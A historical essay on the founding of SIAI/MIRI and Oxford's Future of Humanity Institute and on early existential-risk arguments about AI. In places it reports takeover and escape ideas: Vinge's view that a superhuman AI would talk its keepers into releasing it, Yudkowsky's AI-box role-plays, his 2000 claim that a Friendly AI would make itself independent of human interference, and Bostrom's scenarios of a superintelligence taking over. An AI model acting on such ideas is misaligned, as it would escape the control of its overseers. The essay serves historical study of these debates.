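# The first organisations to treat advanced AI as an existential risk: their founding and reasoning in the 2000s

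## What did "Singularity" and "existential risk" mean around 2000?

Between 2000 and about 2010, a handful of small organisations began to treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible cause of human extinction. The most important were the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which three people founded in the United States in July 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom led at the University of Oxford from 2005 to 2024. SIAI became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Both organisations took their ideas and most of their vocabulary from a few email lists and societies of the 1990s whose members expected technology to transform the human mind and body, and neither began in a computer science department.

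Most of those members were transhumanists, people who believe that humans may and should use technology to exceed their present limits of health, lifespan and intellect. They used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, so a program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can handle the range of problems humans can rather than only one task. The abbreviation caught on only later in the decade, and around 2000 people wrote of "human-equivalent" or "transhuman" AI instead.

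A seed AI is an early program designed to understand and rewrite itself until it becomes superhuman. The term was coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who was one of SIAI's three founders. In August 1999, a member of one mailing list described the coming change as a sea of turmoil that people would have to cross. Yudkowsky replied that this was untrue. Given a worldwide computer network, some seed AI code and a nanotechnology laboratory that somebody had left online, he wrote, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic", or at least that was the idea. Friendly AI, SIAI's name for AI whose goals are benevolent and stay so as it modifies itself, came into use a little later, with Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* of 2001. By then the group had built up so much vocabulary of its own that this book-length document has a glossary of some 45 pages.

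### Three meanings of one word

These people often used the word "Singularity" but disagreed about what it meant. In a September 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), then under its original name, Yudkowsky sorted the uses into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

He called the first school accelerating change and named the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil as its chief advocate. It holds that advances in technology help produce further advances, so change speeds up, and people who expect only as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes underestimate future change. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

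The event horizon school goes back to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer. It argues that human brains have produced all technical and social progress so far, so once technology produces better minds, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. The strong form of the claim is that people cannot predict that future at all, just as they could not know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move unless they played chess as well as it does.

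Yudkowsky put himself in the remaining school, with the British statistician I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion". In such an explosion, machines able to improve machine intelligence produce ever more capable successors, quickly and with little human help. In Yudkowsky's strong version, which he compares to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

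The three core claims support one another, but the three strong claims mostly conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099. This assumes that the period after that arrival is predictable, contrary to the strong event horizon claim, and that progress will keep its old pace, contrary to the strong intelligence explosion claim. Yudkowsky complained about people who mixed the schools together into "Singularity paste", and even more about newspaper readers who understood only that some nerds expected something huge to happen.

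Yudkowsky sorted the senses of "Singularity" into schools only after they were in use. In February 2000 a member of the Extropians list, the main transhumanist forum, explained the Singularity as the time when exponential growth makes the world look very different each morning from the night before. The novelist Damien Broderick (2000) replied only that sleep itself would have disappeared several years earlier. This was an extreme version of the accelerating-change sense. In a message of July 2001, Yudkowsky insisted that the word "really" meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of human predictions, which is closer to Vinge's school than to the one he later claimed as his own. He was correcting people who had confused Vinge's Singularity with a mathematical one, the point in 2029 at which a hyperbola fitted to world population reaches infinity. His 2001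 definition is the most useful of these if it is softened to say that the further future becomes hard, rather than impossible, to predict.

### Vinge's forecast

Much of this goes back to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper that Vinge gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that within thirty years humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

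AI was one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems, and he suspected that the internet might get there first.

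Three of the four routes depended on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on its steady improvement. His paper contains all three of the schools that Yudkowsky later distinguished. Vinge extrapolated hardware progress to get a date, quoted Good on the runaway growth in intelligence that would follow, and held that existing models of the world would be useless afterwards. He did not claim to have invented the word "singularity". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, one of the architects of the modern computer, spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought that von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

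Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a mind of human quality that runs a million times faster, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind. He suggested that a thousand years of dog life at very high speed might never add up to a human insight. Yet he thought even a weakly superhuman machine would be impossible to confine, because it would have years to think for every few moments of its keepers' time and would find helpful-sounding advice that led to its release. He also doubted that built-in rules would work much better, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He counted the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results, but thought others might be more frightening.

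Vinge also described what would prove him wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had accepted an estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed. If they were right, the computers of the day were as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power. Vinge wrote that in that case hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever wake up.

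Little in mainstream AI research encouraged such forecasts in 2000. The field had twice promised far more than it delivered and lost much of its funding, first in the 1970s and again at the end of the 1980s, when the market for expert systems (programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules) collapsed. Many researchers had since begun calling their work machine learning or data mining, names that did not raise the old expectations. The systems that worked were narrow. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess, and other programs took dictation or picked out suspicious credit card payments. Few professionals worked on human-level AI, and announcing it as a goal did not help a young researcher's prospects. Most discussion of it, and of what might come after it, took place outside the mainstream field.

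### The lists and the societies

The Extropians mailing list was the centre of the early discussion. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI entrepreneur Ben Goertzel (2000) described its members as "computer geeks and general high-tech freaks", most of them around California, who wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments. Yudkowsky's email signature in 1999 included the line "Voting for Libertarians". For its first years the list admitted only paying members and forbade them to copy messages to outsiders. Nobody kept an archive in those years, as Yudkowsky (1999) was horrified to learn in June 1999, so part of the early discussion is probably lost.

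The surviving record shows more argument than the label "creed" suggests. In September 1998 the list debated Vinge's idea for two weeks with Vinge taking part, and the selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) opens with a challenge to the analogy that humans could no more understand posthumans than animals can understand humans. The economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited a wider circle to comment. His invitees included both enthusiasts and professionals, among them Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Good himself, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

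Two societies made the milieu look more respectable. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, hoping for a transhumanism that universities could take seriously and that had room for people who were not libertarians. The engineer Eric Drexler had started the older Foresight Institute in the 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines atom by atom, which he had described in his book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler expected enormous benefits from such machines but also worried that some might copy themselves without limit and consume the biosphere, an accident his readers called "gray goo". Foresight therefore had a decade's experience of treating a technology that did not yet exist as both promising and deadly. Yudkowsky had close ties to the institute. Foresight's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future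 Shock Levels* introduced him as a Senior Associate, and according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* he rushed out a new version of his design for a transhuman AI in time for a Foresight gathering in May 2000.

In April 1999, when he was nineteen, Yudkowsky announced a "Singularitarian" mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible (Yudkowsky 1999). He relayed three complaints about the Extropians: they seldom discussed what to do now, none of them had the resources to do it, and too many of their posts were poor. He planned to screen every applicant for time, brains, influence or money, and because the movement had more brains than money, he proposed to relax the standards for any millionaire who showed an interest. The subjects he ruled out included ethics and whether a given future was desirable in principle, which members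 could go back to the Extropians to discuss. This rule is striking because he would soon devote his career to the dangers of AI.

Another list, SL4, opened on 6 February 2000. The name stands for Shock Level Four, the top level of Yudkowsky's scale ranking future technologies by strangeness, where he placed the Singularity. That October, Yudkowsky explained that he had meant the scale to measure what a person could accept calmly, but nearly everyone was using it to describe what fascinated them. SL4 was for people who already knew the basics, and much of the early discussion of superhuman AI took place there.

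### Joy's warning

Bill Joy belonged to none of these groups, which is a large part of why people listened to him. He was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a leading computer maker, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in autumn 1998. He had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, and computers had seemed to him clearly unable to "think". But new work in molecular electronics had persuaded him that by 2030 computers might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would be enough for the robots that Kurzweil and Moravec described.

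Joy was most afraid of technologies that could copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, while one robot, engineered organism or nanomachine can become many. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, but genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups and individuals. He thought defensive shields were about as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop, so the only realistic course he saw was "relinquishment", in which societies would give up the most dangerous lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons. Good's runaway, in which machines redesign their own intelligence, plays little part in the essay, where robots threaten people mainly because they multiply and compete.

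The press took up the essay at once. Markoff (2000) reported on 13 March that Joy had departed from his industry's usual optimism, and quoted a rebuttal from Nathan Myhrvold, on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said that people had made apocalyptic predictions about technology for as long as technology had existed. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called the essay a landmark and "scary stuff". Kurzweil, whose book had prompted the essay, rejected relinquishment. His *Promise and Peril* (2000) held that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight. Joy had no clear plan. When a *Washington Post* reporter asked how he would stop the process, he began to talk about Sun's record as an ethical innovator, then said "I'm trailing off here" and gave up.

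A member of SL4 posted that *Post* article to the list on the day it ran. Three weeks later Greg A (2000), the chief executive of a software company, replied and proposed using his firm's technology to counter the threat of extinction.

### A name for the worst case

Joy wrote about extinction without a general term for what he feared. Bostrom (2002) supplied one in *Existential Risks*. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and called a risk existential if it was both global and terminal. The bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The second possibility includes futures in which people survive but can never recover what they have lost. Bostrom thought a conventional world war, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, or a nuclear exchange between India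 and Pakistan would be horrible but not existential, because humanity as a whole could recover.

A danger can count as an existential risk even if it later turns out not to have been real. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but nobody could be sure at the time, and Bostrom considered that reasonable doubt enough to make the test the first human-made existential risk.

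Bostrom was in the philosophy department at Yale when the paper appeared in March 2002. His ranking of the threats shows how people in these circles viewed AI relative to other dangers. He listed the ways intelligent life might suddenly end, roughly in order of probability, but warned that he meant the order as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody turns it off third. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, ahead of an engineered virus.

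The term "existential risk" became more widely known than Bostrom's definition of it. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), a writer for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank, objected that most people who used the term just meant human extinction, and that Bostrom sometimes wrote as if he did too.

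## Why did an institute founded to build superhuman AI turn to its dangers?

Yudkowsky was already worried about human extinction in July 2000, when he founded SIAI at the age of twenty with the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). But he expected extinction to come from nanotechnology, and he wanted to build a superhuman AI quickly because it might be able to prevent this. Over the next few years he came to regard the AI itself as a danger, and the institute's purpose largely followed his opinions. Most of the evidence for his change of mind is in his own web pages and emails.

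### The race against nanotechnology

On New Year's Day 2000, in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky announced a 400-kilobyte web document that set out a plan for building superhuman AI and proposed an institute to carry it out. "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010," he wrote.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he believed the world was on course to destroy itself with nanotechnological weapons. He thought nuclear weapons had built-in limitations that made nuclear war unlikely, and that nanoweapons lacked those limitations. He admitted that he found the descent into war hard to picture.

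To work out how long humanity had, he estimated when each technology would arrive if work on it continued at the current rate and no other breakthrough came first. He put nanotechnology at 2010 or a little earlier, AI at 2020, and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) at 2040. At that rate, AI would arrive about ten years too late. He thought uploading was too far behind to catch up, but AI looked easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, so he chose AI.

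The year 2010 was therefore a deadline rather than a prediction. Yudkowsky wrote that it was "not the most likely date" for finishing the project, but probably the latest it could be finished ahead of more destructive technologies. He would have preferred 2005, but conceded that his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt was "a touch unrealistic", since he did not expect many people to be using even the first AI software within four years.

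These dates had little support. Yudkowsky called his figures best guesses and did not explain most of them. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's forecast of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995, and chose an earlier date after reports of breakthroughs and new investment. Yet the whole case for hurry depends on nanotechnology coming first. If AI had been due in 2010 and nanotechnology in 2020, someone afraid of extinction would have had good reason to take more time over the AI. Given his own dates, Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could risk being "picky" about what kind of Singularity they got.

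Yudkowsky called this way of choosing between futures "navigation". In principle, the value of an action is found by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability given that action, then adding the results. He said he had never done the arithmetic, but he took two rules of thumb from it: look at how far an action shifts the probabilities, and weigh that shift by the difference in value between the futures. He used these rules to argue that people who thought an uploaded human would make a nicer superintelligence than an AI should not sabotage AI research, even if they were right, because fighting within the movement would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanotechnological war more likely.

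### How the plan was supposed to work

Yudkowsky thought that no single project had the resources to write a whole mind, so volunteers and companies would have to do most of the work. The project would start with Flare, a new programming language. Flare would store programs, their data and their running state in XML, a format for labelled text, so that people and software could attach notes to any part of a program. Flare was the easy part, and Yudkowsky planned to hand it to someone else.

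The harder piece was Aicore, a free framework for AI. Programmers would add a module for each subject they wanted it to reason about, such as a company's cash flow or source code. Yudkowsky modelled it on Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced results in fields from game-playing to circuit design. He considered Eurisko the only real attempt anyone had made at an artificial mind. He expected businesses to adopt Aicore because it would make their software cheaper to write and debug. An industry would then grow up around it, as one had around the free operating system Linux, and pay for much of the remaining work.

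The last program in this line was to be Elisson, the seed AI, which would understand every part of itself, from its low-level code to the reasoning behind its design. Once Elisson showed real creativity, the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days for "a couple of million bucks". Yudkowsky expected the resulting mind to develop full nanotechnology within days, using a small laboratory in the institute's basement, and then to disable the world's nuclear weapons and end death. He estimated that the project would need about $100,000 to start and that $300,000 would fund it for three years.

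Yudkowsky thought hard about what might go wrong, but mostly about what other people might do. He thought the project should be ready to move to Australia or China, or to go underground, if governments banned AI research. If nanotechnology came first, he thought some humans should survive in space stations until somebody could write an AI. The section on that possibility runs to 28 kilobytes, but no heading in the table of contents is about what the AI itself would want. Yudkowsky wrote that the last version before Elisson should have a safe goal system, with almost all the precautions a real AI would need. He also thought that putting AI into all the world's software might be nearly as bad as nanotechnology, but he would not say publicly how.

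The design for Elisson was in a separate document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. Yudkowsky released a half-finished version in September 1998. In the announcement, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)* (1998), he suggested several alternative titles, including "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps" (a Power is a godlike intelligence in Vinge's fiction). He then rewrote the document, and in May 2000 he told the list, in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived".

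On 1 September 2000, five weeks after the founding, Yudkowsky declared large portions of *The Plan to Singularity* obsolete, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He now believed that a small private team might build a seed AI in three stages, with fewer resources than he had thought and without an industry to support it. He also dropped the plan for open-source development. In July 2001 he explained that open source suits things people already understand well, that it needs running code to attract volunteers, and that an AI needs a tightly knit team, at least at the start. These reasons were all practical, and he did not mention the danger of publishing the code of a superhuman mind.

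Yudkowsky had not wanted to found an organisation himself, and in the plan he had advertised for somebody with energy and charisma to do it. He believed he lacked the right personality, and he wanted to spend his time on the AI. At SIAI he took the title of research fellow.

### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky at first thought that nobody needed to tell a seed AI what to want. In 1998 he believed that a goal system, once created, would follow its own logic, and that the AI would form interim goals while it looked for whatever was objectively worth doing. In an email on 14 September 2000, he said he had changed his mind and now thought programmers could also give the AI default goals, in case there turned out to be no "meaning of life".

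He wrote this during an argument on the mailing list about why an AI would want to be friendly. Nine days earlier, another member, Hal Finney, had pointed out that a system cannot choose its own goals from nothing, any more than a person can prove their own axioms, so people would have to direct the early versions. Yudkowsky replied, "Then there's no problem, is there?"

Samantha Atkins objected that any intelligent system may rebel when others block its goals, whether or not it has human emotions. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that an AI whose goal was to be friendly to humans would remove the interference without harming them, because harming them would defeat its purpose. He wrote that "of course" it would invent nanotechnology and make itself independent of human interference, and this did not alarm him. He promised to write a web page about Friendly AI, and added that he could write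 a complete set of instructions for such a mind that day if he had to, though he would need "some dangerous shortcuts".

This confidence rested mainly on introspection. Yudkowsky had started with only interim goals and later added defaults, without his goals reverting to their old form, and he took this as some evidence that an AI could have the same structure. This is poor evidence, because a human who changes his philosophy keeps all his human motives, and a program would have none of these unless somebody put them there.

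By the end of the month, Yudkowsky was raising difficulties of his own. *Frontiers of Friendly AI* (2000) lists examples of questions he considered valid, starting with a possible fault in a seed AI whose goal system looks Friendly and which treats everything it does as a step towards being Friendly. Seven months later, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), he reported that the promised page, begun as a small side paper to *Coding a Transhuman AI*, was now more than twice as long as the rest of that work.

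The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, came out on 15 June 2001, with praise from Drexler and Goertzel at the front. Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that success or failure would have consequences with no upper limit and that the stakes were "simply, the future of humanity". SIAI had now stated in print that its own project could end in disaster.

But SIAI did not slow down. When it became a tax-exempt charity in April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that it was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects and that its long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly. The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* also suggests that SIAI did not favour slowing down. Its table of contents puts a minus sign beside both regulation and relinquishment (Joy's remedy), and a plus sign beside "selective support".

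SIAI stated both aims in one phrase on Form 990, the annual tax return for American charities. It gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The *Timeline* gives this wording for the years 2000 to 2006. However, the word "Friendly" is weak evidence of what the founders were thinking in July 2000, because charities file the form after the end of the year it covers. By then Yudkowsky was well into his Friendly AI paper.

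SIAI began work on Flare on 23 July 2001, with Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. The timing was odd, because Flare was originally meant to win users and credibility for an AI industry that the institute no longer intended to create. Its remaining use was as a language for writing the seed AI, and Yudkowsky did not expect to need it for that until a fairly late stage.

Throughout 2002, Yudkowsky worked both on how to design a superhuman AI and on the dangers of building one. That spring he circulated a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), which divides a general intelligence into five levels, from code at the bottom to deliberation at the top. In March and again in July he played an AI locked in a box, and each time a different volunteer acted as its keeper and let him out.

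### "I'm not ready"

In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalled that a new understanding of optimisation in late 2002 had made him re-examine his 1997 AI proposals. He concluded that, if they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everybody. He realised that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet".

He remembered finding this very hard to say. People who wanted to build AGI respected those who had code, or who at least claimed they could start coding once they had funding. They had no recognised place for someone who intended to build an AGI but could not do it yet and was trying to find out what was missing.

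According to the essay, his beliefs had changed in stages. For a time he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but believed that if people survived long enough, the Singularity would come and would be too intelligent to go wrong. He then accepted Friendly AI as something to take into account, but did not feel that he could really fail at it. He compared himself to a teenager who knows about car accidents but still does not wear a seat belt. He did not grasp until late 2002 that "Nature was allowed to kill me", even if he had good arguments and the best project available.

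Yudkowsky wrote this recollection as a lesson for AGI researchers who he thought were repeating his mistake. It belongs to a series of essays on rationality in which he used his younger self as a bad example, under names such as "Eliezer1997" and "Eliezer2001". Stories told to teach a lesson tend to present a gradual change as a single moment.

A message Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002, quoted by a commenter under the essay, gives the recollection a little support, though the commenter could not tell whether it came before or after the realisation. Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, if anybody would provide at least a hundred million dollars a year. He explained that SIAI worked on AI because humanity was not paying enough attention to support such projects "and Moore's Law goes on ticking". In 2000 he had presented AI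 as the best candidate for creating the Singularity, but here it sounds more like a fallback because nobody would fund the alternative.

The essay also takes up the old argument for speed, now with rival programmers as the threat instead of nanotechnology weapons. Before 2003 Yudkowsky, like the researchers he was criticising, used to say that if a careful project stopped to work on safety, a careless one would overtake it. In 2008 he answered that nobody is "graded on a curve", so being the safest project does not help if it is still fatal.

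A reader whom another commenter identified as Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was not convinced. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so people who worked in Yudkowsky's order were unlikely to be first. The other commenter replied that getting somewhere faster is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. That is a fair reply about the race, but it does not address Legg's worry about concrete designs. The commenter partly conceded that point, saying that thinking about how to build an AGI might teach a researcher something about making it safe.

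### Three dates for the turn

MIRI, which today wants AI development stopped, says in its history that its founders set it up to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It says Yudkowsky recognised the problem with this between 2000 and 2003, while his essay gives the date as late 2002. Wikipedia's article on the institute puts the change of focus in 2005. These accounts conflict less than the dates suggest, because noticing the problem, believing that it could be fatal and changing plans were separate events, years apart.

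The date by which Yudkowsky had noticed the problem is the best documented. He had noticed it by September 2000, within two months of the founding, and his remarks on safe goal systems in the plan are earlier still. It is much harder to establish when he came to believe that failure was a real possibility. In June 2001 he wrote that failure could do unlimited harm, and the only evidence that he did not yet feel this to be a real possibility is his own later account. Late 2002 is plausible and nothing from the period contradicts it, but that date relies on his memory of what he believed.

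The plans changed more slowly. On 30 April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that SIAI needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was thinking of writing a book on rationality to attract talented people. He was evidently still preparing to write an AI, even if he no longer thought he could start. SIAI cancelled Flare the same year. In May 2004 Yudkowsky published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an update on what a Friendly AI should try to do. He joked that it would be badly out of date by late June.

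By November 2005, an encyclopedia entry that a blogger had copied under the title *Yudkowsky* (2005) described SIAI's goal as developing a theory of Friendly AI and implementing it as software. SIAI still planned to write the software, but now intended to develop the theory first.

So MIRI's range is the best of the three answers, if one remembers how small the organisation was. According to the same entry, SIAI's second full-time employee arrived only in March 2004, so a change of direction in 2003 meant a change in one person's work, presumably Yudkowsky's. Wikipedia's date is too late for that change, but reasonable for when outsiders could see it.

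### From Atlanta to a new name

Tyler Emerson, the executive director Yudkowsky had been looking for, joined the institute in March 2004. Michael Anissimov, a volunteer well known among transhumanists, became advocacy director in April. In May, the newsletter *The SIAI Voice* (2004) described the institute as a "nonprofit and community for humane AI research" and still included an "AI Project Update".

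On 2 February 2005 SIAI moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, closer to technology companies and wealthy people. It gave talks on AI and existential risk that year at Stanford University and two futurist gatherings. Yudkowsky also wrote chapters that year for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published in 2008. The first large donations and the first Singularity Summit, a public conference, soon followed SIAI's move.

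SIAI's official mission changed long after Yudkowsky changed his mind. According to the *Timeline*, the mission in May 2007 was "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". SIAI had replaced its own term "Friendly" with ordinary adjectives, but it still promised to develop AGI. The 2010 mission was to develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, to build up a community of researchers, and "to otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". Adopted ten years after the founding, it was the first of the three missions to mention survival, and it no longer committed SIAI to building an AI itself.

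Some people at the institute kept trying to build superhuman AI in the meantime. Goertzel, who had his own designs for AGI, became director of research in September 2007. The following July, SIAI and his company Novamente backed the start of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. Google funded eleven interns to work on it that summer. Yudkowsky had given up open-source development in 2000, and a few months after OpenCog began he published his essay on how he had come to admit that he was not ready to write code. Goertzel's work on OpenCog remained part of SIAI until 2010, so the institute as a whole had not yet made the same turn as Yudkowsky.

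Emerson left early in 2009 and Michael Vassar became president. The organisation was growing, with summer interns from 2008 and visiting fellows from 2009, but it was not well run. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803. SIAI made her its chief compliance officer the following month. It also had no strategic plan until 2011, when another intern, Luke Muehlhauser, worked on one with everybody in the organisation. Muehlhauser became executive director that November, and recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he had spent more than a hundred hours on the plan. The plan described the institute as an organisation for researching the risks of AI and planning for good results from it. Its account of the institute's history did not mention that the institute had set out to accelerate AI.

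SIAI became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013, a few weeks after agreeing to hand the Summit to another organisation. Yudkowsky has written that "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning at the founding and had since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". In April about fifty people came to a party in San Francisco for what Muehlhauser (2013), in *Greetings from The Executive Director*, called its "relaunch" as a mathematics research institute. The new mission was to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, through research, public awareness, advice and, listed last, building such an intelligence itself "as necessary".

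## Why did Oxford found an institute on humanity's future?

Oxford founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 because a rich donor wanted research on the dangers of the new century. Bostrom, who was already at the university, had spent several years working out why the largest of those dangers mattered most. His argument was about extinction in general, with AI as one threat among many. The institute worked mostly on subjects other than AI for its first few years.

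### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

*Existential Risks* began as a talk Bostrom gave at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. He then expanded it and, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, asked Foresight's readers for comments and wondered if it might become a Foresight white paper. In the published version, he thanked Bill Joy, the moral philosopher Peter Singer and SIAI's Brian Atkins, among others.

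Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act. In a crunch, humans survive but never reach "posthumanity", his word for a society of people with far greater abilities and much longer lives. In a shriek, they reach posthumanity, but only in a narrow and mostly undesirable form. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

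This scheme has transhumanist values built into it. If technology stalled for good and ordinary humans lived on in comfort for another million years, that would count as a crunch, and so as an existential disaster. Someone who sees no particular need for people to become posthuman has little reason to class that outcome with extinction. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs and said they should not dominate anyone's thinking.

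AI appears in two of the classes. Bostrom's list of bangs includes a badly programmed superintelligence that wipes out humanity because its makers gave it the wrong goals. In his example, somebody asks it to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He referred readers to a draft of Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI for further analysis. His list of shrieks includes a flawed superintelligence that takes over and carries out its faulty goals. He also described a small group that controls the first superintelligence, which does exactly what they want, and imposes its own values on everyone else.

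Yet Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early. He thought it was practically impossible to ban a technology with large commercial uses, but possible to influence the order in which technologies arrive. He called for "differential technological development", which meant holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He counted superintelligence among the protective ones. Humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, he argued, and a superintelligence could help defend against nanotechnology, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument for haste in *The Plan to Singularity*.

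Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion and did not calculate it. He pointed out that humanity cannot learn to avoid such disasters by trial and error, because it could not recover from the first one. He also complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks. As a rule of thumb, he proposed that people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster.

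### What a delay costs

By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he asked how much humanity loses by settling the rest of the universe later rather than sooner. Stars are burning with nobody to use their energy, so every year of delay wastes resources that could have supported people.

His estimate starts with the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own. He used other writers' estimates that computers built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives enough computing power to run 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer a second. For readers who don't count simulated people, he also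 calculated the loss assuming ten billion biological humans around each star, which still gives more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for developing technology as fast as possible. His reason was that a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and the delays that people could realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. He wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

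He did not show his working for this figure, but the calculation is short. If the resources last T years and humanity has a probability p of surviving to use them, it can expect p × T years of use. A safety measure that adds one percentage point to p but delays everything by D years changes this to (p + 0.01) × (T − D). The delay exactly offsets the gain when D = 0.01 × T / (p + 0.01). If T is a billion years and humanity already has a 99 per cent chance of surviving, D is ten million years. If it has only a 50 per cent chance, D is nearly twenty million, because a delay loses fewer expected years of use when survival is less likely. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay is worth accepting for an improvement of one in a hundred million in the chance of survival.

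Bostrom therefore told utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, that reducing existential risk should be their "priority number one, two, three and four". He thought many other people should agree if they add up the welfare of different people and count future welfare as much as present welfare.

Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on the second condition. He said it could survive "some degree" of discounting, but the degree would have to be tiny. At a steady one per cent a year, the far future is worth so little today that the same percentage point of safety justifies a delay of only a year or two. Most utilitarians reject such discounting because they see no reason why a person's happiness should matter less for coming later, and the figure of ten million years assumes they are right.

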